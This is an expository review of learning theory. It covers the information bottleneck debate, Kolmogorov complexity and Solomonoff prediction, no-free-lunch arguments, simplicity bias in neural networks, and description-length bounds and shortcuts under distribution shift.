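Merging the skies into two groups halves the information about the sky but loses only 0.06 bits about rain. Of all the ways to group the skies, this one minimises the objective if β is between 2.6 and 16.4. Keeping no information about the sky is best when β is smaller, and keeping all four skies separate is best when it is larger.

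The best representation can also be random. It then satisfies

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))),

so inputs that predict similar labels tend to share a representation.

### Two phases of training

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied the information bottleneck objective to neural networks. Each layer T depends on the input X only through the layer before it, so information about both X and the label Y cannot increase from one layer to the next. They argued that hidden layers must compress the input for the network to generalise, because the bound on the error in estimating I(T;Y) from n examples grows as 2^I(X;T)/√n. Each extra bit about the input therefore doubles the bound. But this is an upper bound on the error, so a large value does not show that a network generalises badly.

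Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, then measured both quantities during training. The inputs were all 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits, and a fixed rule almost completely determined each pattern's yes-or-no label. The network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Its hidden neurons used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. They trained the network by SGD on 85% of the patterns, and repeated this 50 times with different starting weights and training samples.

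To calculate the information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's output fell into for every pattern. In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. For most of the remaining 10,000 or so epochs, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second stage the compression phase and believed it largely explained the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

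Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of SGD. After about 350 epochs, the average gradient became much smaller than its random variation between batches. They argued that the weights then wandered almost at random among settings with low training error, which removed unnecessary information about the input. With only 5% of the patterns for training, however, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they blamed the resulting overfitting largely on compression.

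### What the bins measured

The tanh function is strictly increasing, so its output determines its input. For almost any choice of weights, all 4,096 input patterns therefore have different representations in every layer, and I(X;T) is 12 bits throughout training. For continuous inputs, I(X;T) is typically infinite. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) repeated the calculation with smaller and smaller bins. The curves approached a flat line at 12 bits, which showed that the fall in the original plots came from the binning.

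*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) uses a single neuron to show how binning can make a network appear to compress its input. The neuron's input x is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its output is tanh(wx), sorted into 30 bins. With a weight w of 0.1, the outputs cluster near zero, and the binned output carries 2.6 bits of information about x. This binned information rises to 4.9 bits at w = 1, where the outputs spread over all the bins. It then falls to 2.0 bits at w = 10 and 1.2 bits at w = 100, because nearly all outputs are close to −1 or 1 and fall in the two outermost bins. Weights usually grow during training, so the binned information rises and then falls, although the neuron itself never loses any information.

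A ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs can keep spreading as the weights grow. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLUs in the original experiment, every ReLU layer's information about the input rose throughout training. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, and with two other methods of estimating mutual information.

The true value of the information is infinite or constant, so a better estimator would not solve the whole problem. To get an informative number, researchers must assume bins or noise that the network does not have, and the result depends on this assumption. If a linear hidden unit's output has variance 1 and we add noise with variance 1 for the analysis, the information is 0.5 bits. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but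 raises the information to 3.3 bits. The same kind of rescaling undermines flatness as a measure of complexity.

### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information meaningful by adding noise to the hidden neurons during training and use. With moderate noise, a network trained on MNIST made about as many errors as one without noise and learned similar representations. In these networks, information about the input sometimes fell during training.

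This happened because representations of inputs from the same class moved closer together, until the noise made them hard to tell apart. If a neuron receives four equally likely inputs and all four outputs are distinguishable, its output contains 2 bits about the input. This falls to 0.81 bits if training pushes three of the outputs together until they are indistinguishable. The binned information in an ordinary network also falls when representations cluster, because they occupy fewer bins. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiments had tracked real clustering rather than a loss of information.

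Clustering also occurs without tanh. Goldfeld and colleagues found it in a linear network and constructed a small example with leaky ReLUs, which are unbounded in both directions. In large networks, binned information can fail to reveal any clustering. For a convolutional network on MNIST, even two bins per neuron gave nearly all of 10,000 images a unique combination of bins. But the distances between representations showed that images of the same digit had moved closer together in the later layers.

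### Compression and generalisation can come apart

Saxe and colleagues found networks with every combination of compression and generalisation. Some tanh networks compressed and generalised well, while others, trained on 30% of the patterns, compressed but overfitted. Linear networks did not compress and generalised well or badly depending on the training conditions.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of SGD causes compression. They trained tanh networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes this randomness, and saw much the same compression. The change in the gradients that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had observed also occurred in networks that did not compress.

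A network must still learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. In one experiment, the correct output depended on 30 inputs, while another 70 contained only noise. A linear network's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, but its total information about the input did not fall. The network discarded irrelevant information while it was learning the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards.

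Goldfeld and colleagues provide some evidence that preventing compression does not harm generalisation. They trained the noisy tanh network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stopped most neurons from reaching the extremes of tanh. Compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. In the unpenalised network, test loss started to rise after about 3,200 epochs while two of its layers continued to compress. The experiment used a single small network, and the penalty may have improved generalisation in other ways, but the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that generalisation requires compression.

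### The reply from Tishby's side

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount an exchange during the public review of the paper by Saxe and colleagues. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that did go through both phases. The critics tried other estimators and still found no compression phase. Another group later tested a new estimator on the ReLU counterexample and observed both phases.

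*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) partly supports the reply. Using estimators that adapt to the range of each network's outputs, the paper found compression even with activation functions that do not saturate. Penalising large weights increased compression. However, the amount of compression varied greatly with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation.

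Lorenzen and colleagues avoided having to estimate mutual information by training networks whose neurons can output only 256 different values. Because these discrete values are part of the network itself, the mutual information can be calculated exactly. They repeated the original experiment 50 times with tanh and 50 times with ReLU. The output layer compressed with both activation functions. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer compressed with ReLU. Binning therefore does not fully explain the compression originally observed, though such compression does not occur in every trained network.

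In a further experiment, a ReLU network that passed MNIST images through a layer of two neurons showed slight compression, but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but the information in their hidden layers stayed at its maximum throughout training, so the exact calculation revealed little about these more capable networks.

Recent work mostly accepts these objections. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the theory because of them, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) concludes that they undermine the bottleneck as a causal explanation of generalisation. The relation between clustering and mutual information is still under study, including in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026), which compares the two in large modern networks.

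The two-phase account also still appears in work on training methods. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a bottleneck penalty to networks that first predict human-readable concepts and then use them to predict the label. The penalty is meant to make information about the input rise and then fall. Such methods reward compression directly, so they do not depend on whether ordinary training compresses. They can also add noise to keep the mutual information finite.

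### A memorising encoder can look compressed

Even an exact measurement of I(X;T) would not be enough to bound the generalisation gap. The encoder, which is the part of the network that computes T, also learns from the training data. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, discuss a bound that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured in 2019:

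gap ≤ √([2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)] / 2n).

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found a counterexample in 2020. A simple version uses 50,000 training images with coin-toss labels of 0 or 1. The encoder outputs the memorised label for each training image and 0 for every other image. New images almost always get a 0, so I(X;T) is close to zero, and with 95% confidence the formula limits the gap to 0.7 percentage points. The actual gap is 50 points because the encoder stores all the training labels, even though the representation contains almost no information about a new image.

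Kawaguchi and colleagues first proved a better bound for an encoder that does not depend on the training data, such as one trained on another dataset. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is then at most

√([I(X;T|Y) + 1] / n).

The information now appears in the bound directly instead of as an exponent. It is also a smaller quantity, because I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y) excludes the information T contains about the label. In the rain example, it is 1.55 bits for all four skies and 0.61 bits for the two groups. T has roughly 2^I(X;T|Y) typical values for each label, and the bound depends on the logarithm of this number.

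If the encoder learns from the training set S, the bound needs another term:

√([I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1] / n),

where φ is the encoder, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof makes a list of about 2^I(φ;S) encoders that training is likely to return, and applies the first bound to all of them at once. In the counterexample, the encoder contains about one bit for each training label, so the new bound correctly gives no guarantee.

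In the theorem, T can be any layer, and the layer with the smallest total gives the best bound. In the experiments, later layers kept less information about the input, but their encoders contained more information about the training set because they included more of the weights.

Like other measures of information in the weights, I(φ;S) can be very large when training is deterministic. Kawaguchi and colleagues assume finite numerical precision, which keeps the term finite but not necessarily small.

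### How much the encoder term helps

Kawaguchi and colleagues tested whether these quantities predict the generalisation gap. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and estimated the information in the weights by approximating the distribution of weights that SGD visits. The table shows correlations with the gap in log loss. For the representation alone, each column uses the better way of combining layers.

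| Measure | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Information in all the weights | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Information in the representation | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Representation plus encoder | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The encoder term raises the Pearson correlation considerably but hardly changes the rank correlation, so it makes the relation more linear without ordering the networks much better. The result also depends on taking the smallest total over the layers, as in the theorem. Averaging the totals instead gives a Pearson correlation of only 0.28.

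A second experiment used 216 small networks on a problem with two-dimensional inputs and five classes. The researchers held the estimated information in the representation roughly constant during training to test whether the encoder term could explain the remaining differences. The correlation was 0.38 without the term and 0.41 with it. The second figure depends on rescaling the encoder term to the average size of the other term, although the theorem adds the two in the same units. These results are consistent with the theory but are weak evidence that the encoder term is the missing part of the explanation.

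### Description length of representations

The encoder term connects the bottleneck to description length. Yang and colleagues note that the encoder's information about the training set is at most the encoder's entropy, which is at most the expected code length of the weights. They conclude that a network with a short description is also compressive in the corrected bottleneck sense, but a short description limits only the encoder term. An encoder that copies its input has a very short description and discards nothing, so I(X;T|Y) can still be large.

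Sefidgaran, Krasnowski and Zaidi (2025), in *Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring*, measure the description length of the representations themselves. They consider n training examples together with n new ones, and a code for all 2n representations. The code may depend on the examples and the trained encoder, but its length must stay the same when two examples with the same label swap representations. This prevents the code from treating training examples differently from new ones. With C classes, the expected gap in error rate is at most

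√([2M + C + 2] / n),

where M is the expected KL divergence, in nats, from the encoder's distribution of representations to the one that defines the code. If the encoder adds no noise, M is simply the expected code length. For ten classes, 50,000 training examples and M = 500, the bound is 14 percentage points.

Unlike I(X;T), this quantity detects the memorising encoder. Among 50,000 training images and 50,000 new ones, about 50,000 have the label 1. Of these, the encoder outputs 1 for the half it memorised and 0 for the rest. The code needs nearly 50,000 bits to specify which images are in each half, which makes the bound vacuous.

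The bound is also vacuous if every input has its own noise-free representation, even when the network generalises well, because the code then has to specify which representation belongs to which example. M is small only if representations of the same class nearly coincide or overlap because of noise, so the bound is lower when representations cluster as Goldfeld and colleagues observed.

Sefidgaran and colleagues apply their result to systems in which several encoders observe the same object from different viewpoints and cannot communicate. If the representations from two viewpoints overlap, describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately. The bound therefore favours some redundancy, which penalising each encoder separately discourages. A training penalty based on the joint description gave better results than both ordinary training and a separate bottleneck penalty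 for each encoder in every configuration tested with two to eight viewpoints.

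## Why networks favour simple functions, and what counts as simple

Every description length so far depends on a chosen code, and different codes can give very different lengths for the same data. To test whether networks favour simple functions, we need a measure of simplicity that depends as little as possible on the code, and Kolmogorov complexity comes closest to this.

### Kolmogorov complexity

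The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, in a fixed programming language that can express every computation. For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. The first million binary digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them, although gzip could not compress them. A sequence of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

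The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two such languages A and B,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of an interpreter for B written in A. Any program in B becomes a program in A if we put the interpreter in front of it. The constant c is the same for every x, so it becomes negligible for long, complex strings.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string. Suppose a program of m bits could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order of length and output the first whose complexity is above 2m. If m is large, this second program is shorter than 2m bits, but by definition no program that short can output that string. We can still find upper bounds on K by running more programs for longer. But a shorter program that is still running might eventually output the string, and no general method can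 tell whether it will ever stop.

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff used program length to define a prior for prediction. Suppose we feed fair coin tosses to a universal computer as its program. The probability that its output begins with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make the output begin with x, and l(p) is the length of p. (The sum leaves out programs that only add unused digits to a shorter one.) *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a guide to the field, traces the formula to two old principles. Occam's razor favours the simplest explanation, and Epicurus's principle keeps every explanation that fits the data.

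M is a mixture code over all computable predictors. A predictor that takes 1,000 bits to specify has a weight of at least 2^(−1,000), so M's total log loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 1,000 bits on any sequence, however long.

M is not computable either, and no computable predictor can replace it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, bases his proof of this on an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most ½. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every item. But the sequence is computable, so some fixed program predicts it perfectly.

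### A change of language can reverse the ranking

Suppose we have seen ten zeros and want to predict the next bit. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that a Python program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. Another language could have a built-in command for the second sequence and require a longer program for the first.

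For example, suppose "all zeros" takes 20 bits and "ten zeros, then ones" takes 50 bits in one language, while in another the first takes 30 bits and the second takes 5. If these are the only two hypotheses, then after ten zeros the first language gives odds of about a billion to one that the next bit is a 0, and the second gives odds of about 34 million to one that it is a 1. The invariance theorem allows this, since neither program's length changes by more than 45 bits.

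An eleventh zero would rule out the second hypothesis, but a third language could favour a switch after a million zeros. Sterkenburg explains that the complexities per symbol under any two fixed languages converge as the sequence grows, but that for a fixed sequence we can choose languages that make the difference as large as we like. Machine learning datasets have a fixed size, so the constant can matter. A 10-kilobyte interpreter takes 80,000 bits, nearly twice the length of Blier and Ollivier's prequential code for the CIFAR-10 labels.

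Defenders of Solomonoff's prior reply that the versions for different languages almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. To the objection about computability, they reply with computable approximations. Neth argues that these two replies conflict. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations can rule out different sequences. Two approximations are therefore not guaranteed to converge, and may even move towards complete disagreement as the same data accumulate.

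### Does Occam's razor follow?

Solomonoff's predictor favours short programs, and its predictions almost surely converge to the true probabilities for any computable source. Sterkenburg argues that this does not prove that favouring simplicity leads to the truth, because convergence only requires every computable source to have a positive weight. Reducing a source's weight from 2^(−10) to 2^(−1,000) adds 990 bits to the regret bound but does not prevent convergence. The same family of predictors can be written as mixtures with any computable positive weights, including weights that favour some long programs over short ones.

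One reply is that the weights matter for finite data because they determine how much loss the predictor may accumulate before it converges. But this gives no reason to choose one language over another.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, address this by tying the language to what the predictor already has access to, which they call its information vantage point. For a program on a networked computer, this includes the installed software and everything it can download. A predictor then counts as simple if a short command is enough to find or build it. They prove that Solomonoff prediction from this vantage point has a regret against any other predictor of at most

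the information that the other predictor's code adds about the data + a constant.

A predictor can therefore do much better only if its code already contains part of the answer, such as the test labels; random digits in the code do not help.

This supports a preference for short, accessible programs without assuming that the world is simple. But Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, only that no realistic alternative will predict much better. The proof also relies on positive weights, which agrees with Sterkenburg's account of where the guarantee comes from. The predictor still needs unlimited computation.

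### No free lunch

A learner has to prefer some functions over others. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and we have seen the labels of m inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of these functions give each possible label. Averaged over all the functions that fit, every learner is right on unseen inputs with probability 1/k. This is a simple version of the no-free-lunch theorem.

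Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0 to 18 as both inputs and labels. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and equal shares of them give each value of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, but

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with remainders taken after division by 19,

also fits and predicts f(0) = 9. Each function belongs to a class of only 361 functions, the straight lines for the first and cubics with the same two leading terms for the second. The size of the class therefore gives no reason to prefer the line.

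A learner cannot get the preference from past experience alone, because the same counting argument applies if we treat each earlier learning problem as a data point and the next problem as an unseen input.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the average over all functions has little practical relevance. Almost all functions are incompressible, while real problems share much of their structure, and neural networks favour the same kind of structure. In their experiments, networks designed for images also compressed datasets from unrelated fields, and even language models with random weights were more likely to generate low-complexity sequences.

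The code lengths for image labels support the first half of this reply. If the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the chance of compressing them from 166,000 bits to 45,300 with a code fixed in advance would be below 2^(−120,000). Ebtekar and colleagues object that "low complexity" still depends on a language, and that past success cannot justify expecting future success. The second objection is about justifying induction, so it does not affect the narrower claim that networks have worked so far because their preferences matched the data.

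### Random networks prefer simple functions

One way to measure a network's preferences before training is to draw its weights at random many times and count how often each function appears. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this in work published in 2019, using Boolean functions, which map strings of binary digits to a single digit. For networks of ReLUs, they found that the probability P(f) of a function is at most about

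2^(−aC(f) + b),

where C(f) is a measure of complexity and a and b are constants. The result hardly depended on the distribution of the weights. It was therefore difficult to weaken the bias and find out whether it causes good generalisation.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues solved this problem with tanh networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). When the initial weights are large, such networks become chaotic, meaning that small differences in the input can produce very different outputs, and the preference for simple functions weakens. The networks had ten layers of 40 neurons and seven binary inputs, which allow 128 input combinations and therefore 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

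Mingard and colleagues measured each function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and applying a Lempel–Ziv measure, which gives low values to strings with many repeated patterns. They then trained networks to fit 64 of the outputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training data, so a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing on the test outputs.

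Networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 learned simple target functions well. Networks with a standard deviation of 8 fitted the same training data equally well but made many more errors on simple targets. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the function the first group learned most often was typically simpler than the target. Both groups did badly on very complex targets.

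Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough to outweigh the greater number of complex functions, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the doubling exactly cancels the fall in probability, and every level of complexity is equally likely. If the probability is proportional to 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

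Another experiment discarded every function above a set complexity limit. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further steadily increased the random learner's errors but hardly affected the strongly biased networks, which rarely learned complex functions.

The pattern was similar for fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Networks with larger initial weights made more test errors than those with smaller ones, and on MNIST this difference shrank when the researchers corrupted some of the training labels. But large initial weights also make a network more sensitive to small changes in its input, so the experiments do not fully separate a preference for short descriptions from a preference for smooth functions.

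### How far these measures are from program length

The Lempel–Ziv measure detects repetition but misses most other regularities that a program could exploit, so it would rate the binary digits of π as complex. It also depends on the order of the inputs. If the 128 inputs were scrambled, even the function that copies the first bit of its input would look random. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, so the choice of measure may not matter much for functions that networks often produce.

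Even the exact Kolmogorov complexity of a 128-bit string would not establish whether the string is simple, because the constant in the invariance theorem can easily exceed 128 bits. For images, Mingard and colleagues used the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between predicted classes are packed. A function with few boundaries may still need a long program if the boundaries' shapes are irregular.

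The evidence therefore shows that random networks favour functions with repetitive outputs or few boundaries, but not that they favour every function with a short program. Some short programs run for a very long time, and a network with a fixed number of layers may be unable to compute the functions they compute.

### Architecture or optimiser?

Suppose we replace gradient descent with random search, drawing new weights until the network fits the training set S. The chance of ending with a particular function f that fits S is P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f and P(S) is the probability that they fit S. Any bias towards some of these functions then comes only from the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

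Every distribution defines a code, so −log₂ P(f) is a description length for f. By definition, random search favours functions with short descriptions in this code. The experiments show that these functions also tend to be simple by independent measures.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite experiments by Chiang and colleagues (2023) in which networks found by random search generalised well. They also cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that functions much narrower networks can compute occupy a disproportionately large share of a wide network's parameter space. Redundant parameters help explain this. If a spare hidden unit has outgoing weights of zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function.

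Mingard and colleagues tested whether the same preferences predict the results of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For each level of complexity, they multiplied its probability in random networks by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training set. The product matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions SGD found, for both sizes of initial weights and for several targets and training set sizes. An earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, across many datasets and architectures, also found that SGD and random sampling return functions with roughly similar probabilities.

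These results partly support the third claim, that training selects networks because they have short descriptions. Among networks that fit the same data, weakening the preference for simplicity led to more complex solutions and worse predictions on simple targets. But most of the preference was present before training. Gradient descent mostly returned the kinds of functions that already occupied much of the parameter space, so it did not have to favour short descriptions itself.

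Nobody can repeat the random search for large networks, because even if fitting each label took only 0.1 bits on average, random weights would fit 50,000 labels with a probability of 2^(−5,000). Mingard and colleagues also limit their explanation to why large networks generalise at all. They expect the optimiser to matter more in explaining why one network does better than another, and think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases the optimiser adds.

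### Small weights and short programs

Training may also favour simple functions by keeping the weights small. Most large networks are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link between small weights and short programs for looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and have unlimited memory. Each weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. For any p ≥ 1, the smallest value of Σ|θᵢ|^p among networks that compute f satisfies

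min Σ|θᵢ|^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks:

1. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the left side, so a network with a small total has few non-zero weights. A program can list them and simulate the network. If there are N, giving the position of each takes about log₂ N bits, so the program needs about N log₂ N bits.
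2. In the other direction, the positions of the non-zero weights in a large matrix can store a program. A program of n bits needs about n/log₂ n non-zero weights when n is very large. A comparatively small circuit reads the program and runs it.

The second step approaches its limit slowly. For a program of a million bits, n/log₂ n is about 50,000, but Musat's construction uses about 376,000 non-zero weights to store it. Even for a program of a trillion bits, it uses about twice n/log₂ n.

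Musat also proves that minimising the training loss plus a suitable penalty on the weights compresses the data about as well as the best two-part code based on Kolmogorov complexity. The result applies in the limit of very complex tasks, and the penalty's strength has to match the length of the best code, which nobody knows in advance. It also describes only the best possible weights, which training may not find.

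The link does not extend easily to random weights. Musat shows that if the weights of looped transformers are drawn independently, then as the networks get larger, either those with small weight totals become vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks ever output anything. The preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured in ordinary feedforward networks may therefore have no close counterpart in architectures that can run any program.

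Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried to make program length part of the training objective. They proved that some description lengths for transformers approach that of the best two-part code, up to a constant, as the limits on computing time and memory increase. One version is differentiable, so gradient descent can be applied to it. On an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a hand-built solution that had a short description and generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find such a solution.

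## Description length when test data come from elsewhere

A classifier trained on one hospital's X-rays may later be used on another's. The Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds don't cover this case, because their proofs assume that training and test examples come from the same source. A short description can still help with data from a new source, but only under further assumptions about the true rule and the training data.

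### Why the bounds stop at one source

The Occam bound limits how often a predictor is wrong on inputs from the training source. If a predictor is wrong only on inputs that this source never produces, its error rate on the source is zero and no training example can reveal the fault. Two predictors can have the same description length and training error, and therefore the same bound, yet disagree on every input that the source never produces.

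The bound holds in a weaker form if the correct labels stay the same and only the frequency of each input changes. If no input is more than c times as common in the new source as in the training source, the error rate on the new source is at most c times as high. For example, an Occam bound of 6.9% on the training source becomes 69% on a new source with c = 10. If the new source produces even one input that never occurs in the training source, c is infinite.

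A stronger guarantee needs an assumption about the true rule. Suppose one rule gives the correct label for every input from any source, and its description takes k bits. At most 2^k rules have descriptions that short. If each wrong rule among them errs on at least a fraction ε of inputs from the training source, then

n ≥ [k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / ε

examples rule out all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. The shortest rule that fits the data is then the true one, which is right everywhere. For k = 1,000, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this takes about 70,000 examples.

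Even if the true rule is short, a shorter rule may agree with it on every input the training source can produce. That shorter rule has ε = 0, so no number of examples rules it out. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it fits the training data and is shorter than the true rule.

In one of their examples, the task is to recognise a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, and the training data are all strings of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that checks for these two strings can be shorter than the general rule, but it rejects 000111. Longer training strings would solve this, since the list of accepted strings grows while the general rule stays the same length.

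In another example, each training graph is either one cycle with two marked points opposite each other, or two separate cycles with one marked point on each. The true rule checks whether the points are opposite each other on one cycle. A simpler rule, which checks only whether the points are connected, gives the right answer for every graph of these two kinds, so more data from the same source can't help distinguish the two rules.

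### Hiding the text that a shortcut needs

Yang and colleagues study shortcuts in language models that solve problems step by step. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes every intermediate step into one text and can read all of it. A recursive model starts a separate text for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), the model can compute double(2) in a text that contains nothing about the addition.

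The theory gives the recursive model little advantage on new problems from the training source. A transformer that reads the whole text can identify the part that belongs to the current subproblem and apply the recursive model's rule to it. Yang and colleagues prove that this takes a constant number of extra layers and at most a constant factor more parameters. Therefore, if the recursive rule can be described in L bits, some chain-of-thought rule can be described in at most CL + C₀ bits, where C and C₀ don't depend on the task. The Occam bound grows by roughly a factor of C.

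With a new source, the extra text becomes a risk. Call a rule local if it reads only the current subproblem. Suppose a chain-of-thought learner finds a rule f that fits the training data and is shorter than any local rule that fits. Then f must give a wrong answer to at least one training subproblem when that subproblem appears on its own. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose f gives every training subproblem the same answer on its own as it gives inside the full text.
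2. These answers are correct, because f fits the training data.
3. Applying f to the subproblem alone is then a local rule that fits the data.
4. But f is shorter than any such rule, which is a contradiction.

The theorem guarantees only one failure. Its condition can't hold if the training data also include each subproblem on its own, though the learner might still pick a rule that depends on the surrounding text. A local rule that fits the training data is right whenever a training subproblem reappears, whatever text surrounds it, but it may be wrong on new subproblems.

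In the experiments, both kinds of model used the same six-layer transformer to evaluate expressions whose answers were digits from 0 to 9. The recursive model needed fewer examples, but with enough data both were nearly perfect on new expressions from the training source. Yang and colleagues then trained the models on calculations of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
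|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The chain-of-thought model soon did no better than guessing one of ten digits. The recursive model's accuracy dropped sharply only on the longest calculations, where some of the separate texts were also longer than any in training.

Another experiment planted shortcuts in six ways. In one version, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training but not in the test. The chain-of-thought model solved all held-out problems from the training source but only 7.0% of the test problems, and it copied the planted value on 92.7% of the test problems. The recursive model, whose current text did not show this value, solved 87.3%. Across all six versions, the chain-of-thought model's test accuracy was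 between 0.3% and 14.7%, and its answers matched the shortcut in 70% to 99% of cases.

These errors are not random. But the experiments measured accuracy rather than description length, so they don't establish that the networks learned the shortcuts because the shortcuts had shorter descriptions. The recursive model also had its advantage because its designers knew in advance which text was irrelevant.

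### Description length as a training objective

If the true rule is the shortest one that fits, minimising description length should find it. Ordinary training doesn't do this directly, and the usual weight penalties measure magnitude instead. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) used the code length of the whole network as the penalty in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They write each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 has a short code, while 0.02234 has a long one because it equals 1117/50,000. A penalty on magnitude would prefer 0.02234 because it is smaller.

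They compared this MDL objective with an L1 penalty (the sum of the absolute weights), an L2 penalty (the sum of the squared weights), and no penalty except a cap on the network's code length. The networks were small and recurrent, meaning that they read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a memory of earlier symbols. Their task was to predict the next symbol in six artificial languages, including matched brackets and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep".

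The search started from networks that already predicted each language perfectly, so the experiment tested whether an objective preserves a correct solution. Gradient descent can't minimise the MDL objective, because the code length jumps when a weight changes, so the search used a genetic algorithm, which made random changes to a population of networks and kept the best ones. The table gives the results for the English fragment, with losses relative to those of the true grammar.

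| Objective | Network size in bits | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct starting network | 870 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MDL | 414 | 0.0% | +2.0% |
| L1 | 1,215 | −1.0% | +12.6% |
| L2 | 1,330 | −1.3% | +21.0% |
| Size cap only | 2,625 | −4.0% | +39.4% |

Every objective except MDL produced networks that overfit, predicting the training sentences better than the true grammar does. MDL had the lowest test loss in all six languages.

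For English, however, MDL replaced the correct network with one less than half as long, which had almost the same training loss but gave zero probability to some symbols that can occur. Its test loss is finite only because Abudy and colleagues replaced zero probabilities with a tiny positive number, and the same is true for the other three objectives. The training data were too few to justify the correct network's extra 456 bits.

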